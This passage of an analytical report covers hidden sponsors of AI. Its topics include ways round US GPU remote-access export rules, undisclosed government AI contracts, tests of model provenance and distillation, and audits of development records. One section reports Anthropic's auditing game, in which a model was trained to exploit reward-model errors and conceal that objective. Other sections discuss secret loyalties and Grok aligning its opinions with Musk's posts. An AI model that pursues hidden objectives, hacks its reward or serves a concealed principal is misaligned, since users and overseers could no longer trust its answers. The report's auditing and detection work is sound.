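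Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. The objection seems strong, because BIS had told the industry for years that computing services were outside its rules. WilmerHale adds that it's unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, since BIS had supported a bill that would have given it that authority. BIS can reply that it still regulates only the chips and what their holders do with them. No court has yet decided the question.

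### Ways round the rule

A Beijing company that wants 2,800 H100s without a licence could rent 700 from each of four unconnected operators. That comes to about 11.1 million TPP at each operator, just below the threshold. If each operator has 2,000 H100s, the company would use 35% of each data centre, so it wouldn't be the main user under the older rule either.

This is harder to arrange than it looks. The rule adds up all the restricted customers at a site, so another Chinese customer with 58 chips would take that site over the threshold. BIS also counts linked data centres as one if they pool their resources, even if the link is only digital, so an operator can't just divide a large contract among its own connected sites. But the four unconnected operators needn't know about each other, and if the company runs separate experiments at each, it has no reason to link them. Someone would have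 to compare customer lists across operators to catch this, and the rule doesn't require anyone to.

The rule covers access through an intermediary, such as a reseller. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also wants it to cover a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but trains a model for a Chinese company. That goes further than the 2024 proposal, whose ownership and control tests would have missed such a customer.

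But a chip supplier has to learn about that client from the data centre, which has to learn about it from the reseller, and each loses business if its answer stops the sale. The presumption of knowledge works well when information is missing, but less well against false documents, because a supplier with plausible records can argue that it had no reason to doubt them. The Thai orders suggest that suppliers should contact the supposed end user themselves, though the Supermicro allegations suggest that even a visit can fail to expose the deception.

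Someone who buys chips inside the United States avoids these checks. The Florida defendants allegedly bought through an American company, and the straw buyers in Texas allegedly said the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Smuggling the chips out afterwards was already illegal, so the new rule adds little in such cases.

Data centres are also exempt if they provide restricted companies with computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can also train a language model, so enforcing this limit depends on how well someone can check what the customer is running.

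In November 2026 Nvidia introduced a simpler test, telling data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This resembles BIS's 50% test, but a large data centre could meet Nvidia's requirement and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese customers.

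### Cost, privacy and domestic sponsors

Holland & Knight describes the rule as a significant new burden on companies throughout the supply chain. The threshold doesn't save a large operator much work, because the operator has to find out which customers are Chinese-owned before it can tell whether they together use more than 12 million TPP. An operator with ten big tenants can do this in a few weeks. One that rents to thousands of small firms may prefer to refuse anyone whose ownership looks complicated, including firms with nothing to hide. Operators could start by checking the largest contracts, since a customer who rents four chips adds little to the total.

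The privacy objection is harder to answer. A data centre's customer list is a trade secret, and under the rule the data centre shares customer information with a chip supplier that may also sell to its competitors. Customers may also not want the supplier to know how much computing power they rent. An independent auditor could check ownership and tell the supplier only whether the data centre is above the threshold, though BIS would have to accept this as enough. An audit would protect confidentiality better than passing customers' names up the supply chain, and would let one auditor notice the same customer at several data centres.

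The checks may also make some users harder to identify. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the controls will raise costs for Chinese AI firms but give Chinese chip makers the whole domestic market. A developer that trains on Chinese chips in China doesn't have to reveal anything to an American supplier. Defenders of the rule can answer that it identifies users only as a means of limiting China's access to the best chips.

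For finding hidden sponsors in general, the rule's larger gap is that it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent chips. It also doesn't cover sponsors from most other countries, so a British billionaire could secretly pay for a model trained in Norway without falling under any of its ownership tests.

Extending customer checks to Americans would raise stronger privacy objections, because the government could end up with a list of who trains what. A high threshold, such as 10^26 operations, would partly answer these objections because it would cover few customers. Reaching it in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, on the same assumptions as before. But for now an American who wants to train a model anonymously can rent that many chips in Texas through a shell company. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to establish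 that the customer wasn't a foreigner, while the 2026 rule doesn't require the provider to ask the customer anything.

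## Governments as undisclosed clients

The US government wants to know who rents AI chips, but it also buys a lot of AI itself, and those purchases can be hard to trace. Most of this secrecy is lawful, but public bodies have adopted systems that legislators had never heard of, and some people who helped build military AI didn't know who the client was.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon announced Project Maven, but few outsiders knew that Google was helping to build its software. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the project's team in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military data, starting with software that picks out cars, buildings and people in drone images.

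Google's contract for Project Maven ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). A prime contractor like ECS signs with the government and hires subcontractors, whose names may not appear in public records. Jack Poulson, who runs a database of government contracts at the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, told Marketplace that the federal procurement records for Maven don't mention Google and that such arrangements are deliberately obscure. He may be right, but agencies also use prime contractors for convenience, and The Intercept cites no evidence that anyone chose ECS to hide Google.

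Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google replied that the software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses". Hundreds of employees signed an open letter against the contract, and several resigned. Executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2019) reported that internal documents showed Google expected it to grow to $250 million. In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract.

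The disclosure mattered because it reached people whose work Google needed. Reaching them may no longer be enough. Employees objected again when Google signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026, but they seemed to have less leverage, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

The public record of Maven has since shrunk. In 2021 Poulson used summaries of ECS's contracts to map which technology companies were supplying AI to the military. In *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased*, Poulson (2024) reports that one of those contracts, code-named Pavement, had vanished from both public procurement databases and wasn't on the official list of deletions. A Pentagon spokesperson later cited exemptions for national security information and for agencies outside the normal procurement rules. Two similar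 contracts from his map, worth $117 million and $190 million, stayed online. Tech Inquiry had kept a copy of the Pavement record, so people who knew where to look could still find it, but newcomers searching the official databases would not.

### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

Software given to a government as a gift can bypass procurement altogether. In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement that gave the city free use of software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Type Investigations (2018), working with The Verge, found that the idea came from James Carville, a Democratic strategist whom Palantir paid as an adviser. The New Orleans city council doesn't approve police contracts, and because the software was free, it didn't need a budget line where the council might have noticed it.

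A police analyst could enter a nickname, a phone number or part of a number plate, and the software searched police files, jail phone calls and social media for that person's connections. The analysts started with shooting victims and drew up a list of about 3,900 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The police used the software's results to decide whom to summon to meetings that combined a threat of prosecution with an offer of job training.

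In return, the city gave Palantir free access to police and other data to train the company's crime forecasting. Palantir's marketing staff later cited New Orleans when they offered the Chicago police a similar package for about $3 million, but Chicago didn't buy it.

No rule required anyone to tell the council about the programme, and its president and the head of its criminal justice committee first heard of it from reporters, six years after it began. Defence lawyers hadn't known either. In one gang trial the government handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence that reportedly never mentioned Palantir. The programme wasn't strictly secret, since Carville had praised it on the radio in 2014 and a writer for the ACLU, the civil liberties group, had heard a conference presentation about it. But Palantir's public descriptions left out the forecasts about individuals.

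Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement. Type Investigations (2018) also covered the case of Kentrell Hickerson, who challenged his racketeering conviction because prosecutors hadn't disclosed any Palantir material. The district attorney's office said the software had played no role in his prosecution. His lawyer said one of the prosecutors had admitted in court to being an "end user" of it. A judge later allowed subpoenas for the mayor's records.

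The ACLU wants laws that make police ask elected officials before they adopt surveillance technology. Such a law could have exposed the Palantir agreement, but it also has to cover tools that the police don't operate themselves. New Orleans limited police use of facial recognition in 2022, but a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, still ran about 200 cameras with facial recognition and sent alerts to officers' phones. When the city wrote its rules, it assumed that the police would do the searching, The Marshall Project (2025) points out.

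Project NOLA's founder says he was open about the arrangement from the start, while the ACLU of Louisiana says it broke the city's ordinance, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* The Washington Post described the system in May 2025. Bolts reports that city officials then moved to authorise live facial recognition and scheduled a council vote, which gave the public a proposal to debate.

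### Workers who didn't know the client

The people who labelled Maven's images had much less chance to protest against the project than Google's engineers, who could do so once they found out about it. In October 2017 Google sent raw images to CrowdFlower, a company that splits large jobs into tiny tasks for online workers. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that the software could learn to tell them apart.

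An account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed to The Intercept that the workers hadn't known they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could show their names but most stayed anonymous. Workers therefore couldn't infer military work from a client's anonymity, since a maker of driverless cars might look the same. The executive also said he knew of no discontent among the workers, but this is poor evidence that they didn't mind, since most of them probably still didn't know who the client was.

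The evidence about Appen's work for the US military is less direct. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that Appen, an Australian data company, had US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, including two for work on the Somali language. Ismail, a Somali refugee working from a camp in Kenya, transcribed muffled Somali recordings for Appen on a platform that hid even the project manager's name. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks were for the military. They requested records from US military units, and one sent 720 fully redacted pages.

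Knowing a client's name may not help workers much if they don't know what the client does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) describes workers on the platform Toloka who trained facial recognition for NTechLab and Tevian, two suppliers of Moscow's surveillance system. They could often see which company had posted a task but learned little about its purpose. One worker in India was troubled to hear that he might have contributed to political surveillance.

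Kauffman, who has done data work herself, suggests letting workers tick a box to opt out of weapons and surveillance projects. This would respect their conscience without revealing a client's name, but the platform would have to know each task's purpose and label it honestly. It also wouldn't help when a company collects speech recordings first and sells them to an air force later, as Appen could do with its catalogue.

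### Frontier models on classified networks

The Pentagon has disclosed more about who supplies its newest AI than about the terms of the deals. In July 2025 its AI office, the CDAO, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). These are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and don't have to appear on the government's main spending website.

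The announced ceilings are also a poor guide to spending. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that by spring 2026 the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement. The Cyber Command contract in the title was for $3.5 million of training on OpenAI's platform. It was in a public database, but readers needed an account to see it.

The Intercept had to sue to see the terms of AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They show that the companies would advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own products, and that the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and plans. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted what these were.

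An amendment of 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI place engineers with combat commands. The government withheld the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but one could appear in their agreements on classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for.

It is unclear which version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is final. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one version asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI says the clause came from a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the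 confirmation hours later.

The clause is a good example of how a client can order a change that outsiders can't see. Even if OpenAI had agreed to it, though, the result wouldn't be a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because a model that rarely refuses serves whoever is using it.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the Pentagon didn't immediately answer a question about their financial terms. Two months later Warren (2026), a US senator, complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that Congress had received no meaningful details, and requested the full text of the agreements with eight companies. She also asked why the Pentagon chose Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model.

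The public knows more about the deal that failed. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge overturned one designation in August 2026, but a second, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in September. By then, an official said, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

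Here too, Anthropic's models had reached classified settings largely through another company, Palantir, and its Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A developer in that position may know little about how the military uses its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in a particular American airstrike in Iran, and he said he didn't know.

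Outsiders can test the commercial versions of these models and examine the internals of open ones, such as Nvidia's. But the military uses versions tuned for government, and outsiders can't see what the tuning changed.

### Who would test for loyalty to the government

Several US agencies can inspect the models the government uses, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that these agencies have a strong incentive to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state. But they all belong to the executive branch, so they have no incentive to check whether a model favours the executive branch.

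The paper argues that AI companies could build secret loyalties into their models without a president ordering it. The companies depend on the executive for contracts, security approvals, and decisions about chip exports and antitrust cases. If the same government also evaluates their models, they may guess what it wants and provide it without being asked. The paper compares this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two courts thought the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

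"No incentive" is too strong. The executive branch has many competing agencies, and an intelligence service would want to know if its software were protecting the head of a rival department. A new president would also be glad to expose software loyal to the previous one. But testers who find a hidden loyalty may have to report it to the person it benefits, and the results are classified. The essay gives no example of a model loyal to an American official, so it identifies a gap in the checks without showing that anyone has exploited it.

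Such a test would also have to separate loyalty from obedience, since a military system is supposed to follow its commanders' lawful orders. One way would be to have the model summarise two intelligence files that differ only in whether they embarrass the defence secretary or a senator from the other party, and then compare the summaries.

The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which already audits agencies for Congress. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former scientific advisory body. Until an evaluator exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models, which congressional offices largely use. This would help Congress, but researchers would learn little about a version tuned for the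 Pentagon.

### What secrecy protects

Governments have strong security reasons to hide some of this. An enemy who knows which model a command uses can practise on the commercial version and look for images or phrases that fool it. Poulson's map also supports the case for secrecy, though he probably didn't intend it to, because a foreign intelligence service could have drawn the same map from the same public summaries.

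The case for secrecy is weaker for some contract terms than for others. An enemy learns almost nothing from reading that a contract forbids using a model to spy on Americans. A limit on autonomous weapons is more sensitive, because an opponent who knows that a weapon must wait for a human decision may be able to exploit the delay. The government could publish the first kind of term and let cleared inspectors check the second.

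Inspectors with security clearances could read the whole contract and test the model the military runs. The Pentagon's inspector general has already examined Maven's contracts and published a redacted report, as Tech Inquiry notes, so some inspection of secret AI work is possible. But an inspector general works inside the department, and the president can remove him. A GAO team would be more independent, though its members would still need clearances and access the executive controls. It would also answer to Congress, whose majority may not want to embarrass a president of its own party.

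Members of Congress can demand documents and withhold funding, which gives them more power than an inspector. Warren's letter shows how little information a single senator can get by asking. A committee majority could issue a subpoena, but its members might have to read the answers in a secure room and couldn't tell voters what they found. They could still attach conditions to the next defence budget, but only if they knew the system existed.

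## What tests of a finished model can reveal

Outsiders who can't read a government's contracts or a company's payment records can often still query the finished model. They may want to know which earlier models it derives from, or whether somebody has made it serve a hidden principal. Researchers have made much more progress on tracing a model's ancestry than on detecting hidden principals.

Black-box tests use only a model's answers. White-box tests also examine its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so they work only if the developer publishes the weights or gives the tester access to them.

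### How a provenance test works

Suppose a startup says it trained its model from scratch, and a rival suspects that the startup fine-tuned the rival's published model, F. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the startup's model should still give the same outputs as F unusually often. But any two language models give many of the same outputs, because they learned the same languages from much the same internet text. The tester therefore first has to measure how often independently trained models match.

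Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with control models, which resemble the possible parent in purpose but can't be ancestors of the suspect. Their test goes like this:

1. The tester collects a large number of short, random text openings, leaving out any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. The tester gives every opening to the suspect, the possible parent and the controls, and records the first token each model adds.
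3. The tester counts how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent and with each control.
4. For each control, the tester calculates whether the parent's lead is too large to be luck. The verdict is descent only if the parent clearly beats every control.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 openings and three controls:

| Model compared with the suspect | Same next token | Share |
|---|---|---|
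| Possible parent F | 540 | 54% |
| Control A | 410 | 41% |
| Control B | 380 | 38% |
| Control C | 360 | 36% |

Control A comes closest, 13 points behind F. To judge that lead, the tester divides it by the amount of random variation to expect. The average of the two shares is 0.475, so z = (0.54 − 0.41) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1,000) ≈ 5.8. If F and A were really equally close to the suspect, a lead this large would turn up less than once in 100 million tries. F's leads over B and C are larger still, so the tester concludes that the startup's model probably derives from F. (The method accepts a 5% risk of error overall. With three controls, it therefore requires a probability below 1.7% for the clearest lead, 2.5% for the next and 5% for the narrowest.)

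If the tester adds a control D that agrees with the suspect on 515 openings, F leads it by only 2.5 points and z falls to about 1.1. Luck alone would produce such a lead about 13% of the time, so the tester can't conclude anything. If the tester used 10,000 openings and the shares stayed the same, z would rise to 3.5 and F would pass. But F might have that small lead because its developer and the startup bought similar training data, so the test can show that the resemblance is real but not that descent caused it.

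### How accurate the tests are

The results of Nikolić and colleagues show the same trade-off. They tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With 3,000 openings, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models. With 1,000 or fewer openings, it produced somewhat fewer false matches but missed more true parents.

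The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues kept only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% in a group of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied group. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, because otherwise the ordinary resemblance between coding models looks like descent. Heavy retraining can also wipe out the resemblance between parent and child. The researchers didn't test developers who deliberately disguise a model, and none of their models had more than 4 billion weights, small by commercial standards.

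Changing the format of the questions can also spoil the comparison. A tester may give the parent plain text to continue but have to question the suspect through a chat window. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem with multiple-choice questions, and uses shared mistakes much as a teacher does to catch pupils who copied. It selects questions that the parent answers wrongly, confidently and in the same way whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model answers differently. In one comparison, a model fine-tuned from Qwen-2.5-7B gave its parent's answer to 39 of 40 such questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10. With 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

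Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. The 2025 test recognised only 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate, mostly because of the mismatch in formats. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, the 2025 test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, but Stemma still did best when false alarms had to be rare.

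A 1% false-alarm rate is too high when there are many candidates. Suppose an investigator compares an anonymous model with 200 possible parents, one of which is the real one. The test will probably flag the real parent, but it will also flag about two other models, so any model it flags is probably not the parent.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by judging all the candidates together. The method checks whether any candidate is suspiciously close to the suspect model, sets the closest one aside as a probable ancestor, and repeats until the rest look equally distant. This also suits models with several ancestors, such as a fine-tune of a fine-tune. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. Qiu and colleagues prove that, given enough prompts,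 it misses a true ancestor at most 5% of the time. Their guarantee against including unrelated models is weaker, because it requires a clear gap between the ancestors and everything else. They also used 100,000 prompts by default, which a commercial service might notice or charge a lot for.

A tester with access to the weights can avoid some of these problems. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares the weights directly, without prompts. Its method separated true descendants, including compressed ones, from models that had only learned to behave alike. But it works only on models with compatible designs, and it can't determine which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover that order by using the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it was fine-tuned on.

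Stemma's creators and *Training Leaves Traces* both warn against treating a score as proof of wrongdoing. A company falsely accused of copying could lose customers before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Anonymous models and undisclosed parents

In the best-known cases of hidden origin, someone disclosed who made the model or found a label identifying the developer before statistical tests were needed. Developers often try out new models anonymously on comparison sites, where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In spring 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot and two variants appeared on one such site, Chatbot Arena. OpenAI then launched GPT-4o and confirmed that it was one of the variants. In August 2025, an image model called "nano-banana" became popular on the same site, and Google said later that month that the model was its own.

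Many users had guessed both makers correctly, but those who took Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model were wrong. A provenance test against DeepSeek's published models would have given them better evidence, but it could only have linked Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek or found no link. To identify Xiaomi, the tester would have had to include Xiaomi's earlier models, and Hunter Alpha would have had to derive from one of them. Such a test can't identify the developer of a model trained from scratch, because that model doesn't derive from an earlier one.

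A simpler method revealed Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, a developer who calls himself Fynn on X read Cursor's traffic by routing it through a program on his own computer. Within hours of the launch, he found the model's identifier in plain text in an outgoing request. The Decoder credits Kimi employees who examined the model, and both accounts may be true. Fynn's method was quick and convincing, but it depended on Cursor leaving a recognisable name in the request.

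Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later explained that the company chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained it further, first on a large collection of mostly code and then by trial and error on realistic programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company started from Kimi's weights again when it built Composer 2.5.

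It's hard to say whether a provenance test would have recognised Kimi in Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. Most base models are retrained far less than that, and these tests tend to fail on heavily retrained models. Kimi K2.5 also has about a trillion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the largest model in Stemma's trials. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so a tester would have had full access to the suspected parent.

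### Distillation as hidden ancestry

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Comparing the two models' weights won't reveal this, because the student's weights weren't derived from the teacher's.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. Google said attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone its Gemini chatbot. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If the agencies are right about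 Moonshot, Composer 2 may also derive partly from American models.

According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials replied in talks in July that distillation is a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. DeepSeek has also answered part of the accusation. It told reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1 that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have included text written by other AI systems.

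The accusers rely largely on their own records of who sent which requests and from where, which outsiders can't check. A test of the student would be easier to check. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that compares the student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, the test measures both versions' loss on that teacher's answers, which is lower when a model predicts the answers better. The teacher's score is the earlier version's loss minus the student's.

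The earlier version matters because some teachers' answers are easier to predict even before the training. Suppose, as an invented example, that teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.20 under the earlier version and 0.90 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.80 and 0.72. The loss fell by 0.30 for A and only 0.08 for B, so the training moved the student mainly towards A. Comparing only the student's losses would pick B instead.

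In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 student models the researchers had trained. It also identified the correct teacher from ten candidates for seven published models whose makers had openly distilled DeepSeek-R1. The researchers could identify the teacher after as few as 32 training examples.

The task gets harder when the real teacher may not be on the list. The method confirmed distillation for 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, but only one of the seven students of an ordinary Llama model. When the researchers calibrated the method without a given teacher and then left that teacher off the list, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

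The tester also needs the student's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services don't provide, and access to the teacher's full reasoning matters even more. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of its students. OpenAI's reasoning models don't show users their full reasoning, so the method is weakest for some of the teachers that matter most in the dispute.

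Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose history is unclear, and call the results preliminary. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the most likely teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which is consistent with R1's release between QwQ's preview and its final version. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top. R1 also favored the unusual characters that o1 tends to use, and the effect was about 13 times as large as in students that the researchers had deliberately trained on o1's answers. That could mean heavy use of o1, but the effect is so far outside the known range that other explanations are hard to rule out. One is a poorly matched comparison model, since the researchers used an older and much smaller DeepSeek model.

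For OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, the method ranked R1 and the QwQ preview highest, which would mean OpenAI learned from the company it accuses. The researchers put little weight on this because they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and used GPT-2 XL instead. The result for R1 itself probably also deserves caution, because one of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research. The result could still be right, but another group ought to repeat it.

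A developer that expects others to copy its model can watermark the model's answers by giving them a faint statistical pattern. The detector in *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for traces of that pattern in text from a model suspected of having been trained on those answers. Further training on clean data makes the traces in the text fade, but a tester with access to the suspected model's weights can still find them easily.

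Even strong evidence that a student model learned from a teacher model wouldn't show that anyone intended it. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to read the public documentation of four unusually open model releases and of everything they depended on. They found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains up to eight steps long. The research model DR Tulu, for example, had learned partly from Claude Sonnet 3.7, through data that came from another system. The developers didn't know about some of the dependencies.

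A model can also help make another by filtering the new model's training data or grading its answers. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, this often leaves little or no trace in the weights. If the developer has not recorded these links, tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal them. The researchers' total is a minimum because it includes only what developers disclosed.

### Looking for a hidden principal

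Testers can investigate a suspect model's ancestry by comparing it with other models, but when they look for a hidden principal, they often don't know whether one exists, whom the model might favour, or when.

Sometimes users can see the favouritism. In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users saw that the chatbot sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on contentious subjects such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in Grok's system prompt to consult Musk. He guessed that the model did so because its training had taught it that Musk owns xAI.

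A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to stop this.

That explanation is plausible, partly because Willison had reached a similar one independently. But outsiders could see only the searches and the prompt, so they couldn't check whether training had rewarded agreement with Musk. Questioning a model can therefore reveal that it favours someone without revealing why. The favouritism was also easy to detect in this case, because Musk is famous and Grok displayed its searches.

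Anthropic tried a harder case in 2025 in what it called an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to identify it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that grades answers during training, by exploiting that program's known errors. If a reward model wrongly gave extra marks for long answers, for instance, a model with this objective would write long answers even when users wanted short ones. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

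Three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. The team that failed could only prompt the model and read its answers, with no access to its training data or internals. Successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to find training documents about the grader's errors. In some cases, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked about as well.

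This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the game involved only four teams and one model. The team that failed lacked both the data and the internals, so its failure doesn't show which of them an auditor needs more. The model's objective also didn't benefit any person, so the game is only indirect evidence about hidden sponsors. United Nations University notes that the model revealed its objective more readily when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it wrote its own, which is a clue outsiders could use.

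Inspection of the training data also worked better than outside questioning on the narrow secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied.

If an auditor questions a model from the outside and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no secret loyalty. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has one, and uses a test that catches one in ten such loyalties and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. An auditor who wants stronger evidence has to ask the developer for its training data and logs.

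### Ancestry and sponsorship

Suppose a foreign ministry secretly paid a small software firm to fine-tune Alibaba's open model Qwen into a news summariser that flatters the ministry. A perfect provenance test would identify Qwen as the parent model but would not reveal the ministry's role. People who misread the result might well blame Alibaba, which neither paid for the summariser nor knew about it. If the firm had trained the summariser from scratch instead, the test would correctly find no parent.

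The parent's name can still be useful because it gives an investigator somebody to ask. In Cursor's case, both Moonshot and Fireworks AI knew about the deal. But anyone can download an open model without signing a contract, so its developer may not know who is using it.

A provenance test can also expose a false claim about a model's origin. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* suggests that a sponsor who outsources fine-tuning could test whether the contractor's claim to have started from the agreed model is true, and whether later updates still derive from that model.

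Some developers have honest reasons to keep a model's origin private, and *Training Leaves Traces* acknowledges that provenance tests may conflict with their reasonable expectations of anonymity. Intruding on that anonymity may be justified to enforce a licence or trace a security flaw. It is harder to justify as a way to find a hidden sponsor, since even a perfect provenance test can't show who paid. To connect the ministry to its news summariser, an investigator would need the contract, the payment records or somebody at the software firm willing to talk.

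## What audits of development records can show

A development record is the set of documents and logs that show how a developer made a model, including data, code, training runs, approvals, contracts and payments. The software firm that built the ministry's news summariser would have left traces of the order in this record, because it had to get examples of flattering summaries, run the training, pay for the chips and bill somebody. An auditor who can read the record doesn't need to guess the sponsor's name in advance, whereas someone testing the finished model does.

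### What to ask for

An auditor of the summariser would want at least eight kinds of record:

| Record | What it could show about a sponsor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and changes | Who supplied the flattering summaries, and when | Why the firm wanted them |
| Code history | Who changed the programs that train and grade the model | Whether somebody asked for the change |
| Logs of training runs | Which runs produced the released model | Runs that nobody logged |
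| Approvals | Who accepted the new data and the release | Who put pressure on them |
| Access lists | Which people, including outsiders, could alter the model | What they did with their access |
| Contracts | Who could give the firm orders, and what they ordered | Spoken promises and side letters |
| Invoices and bank records | Whose account the money came from | Who stands behind the account |
| Compute bills | How much computing power the firm paid for | What the chips were doing |

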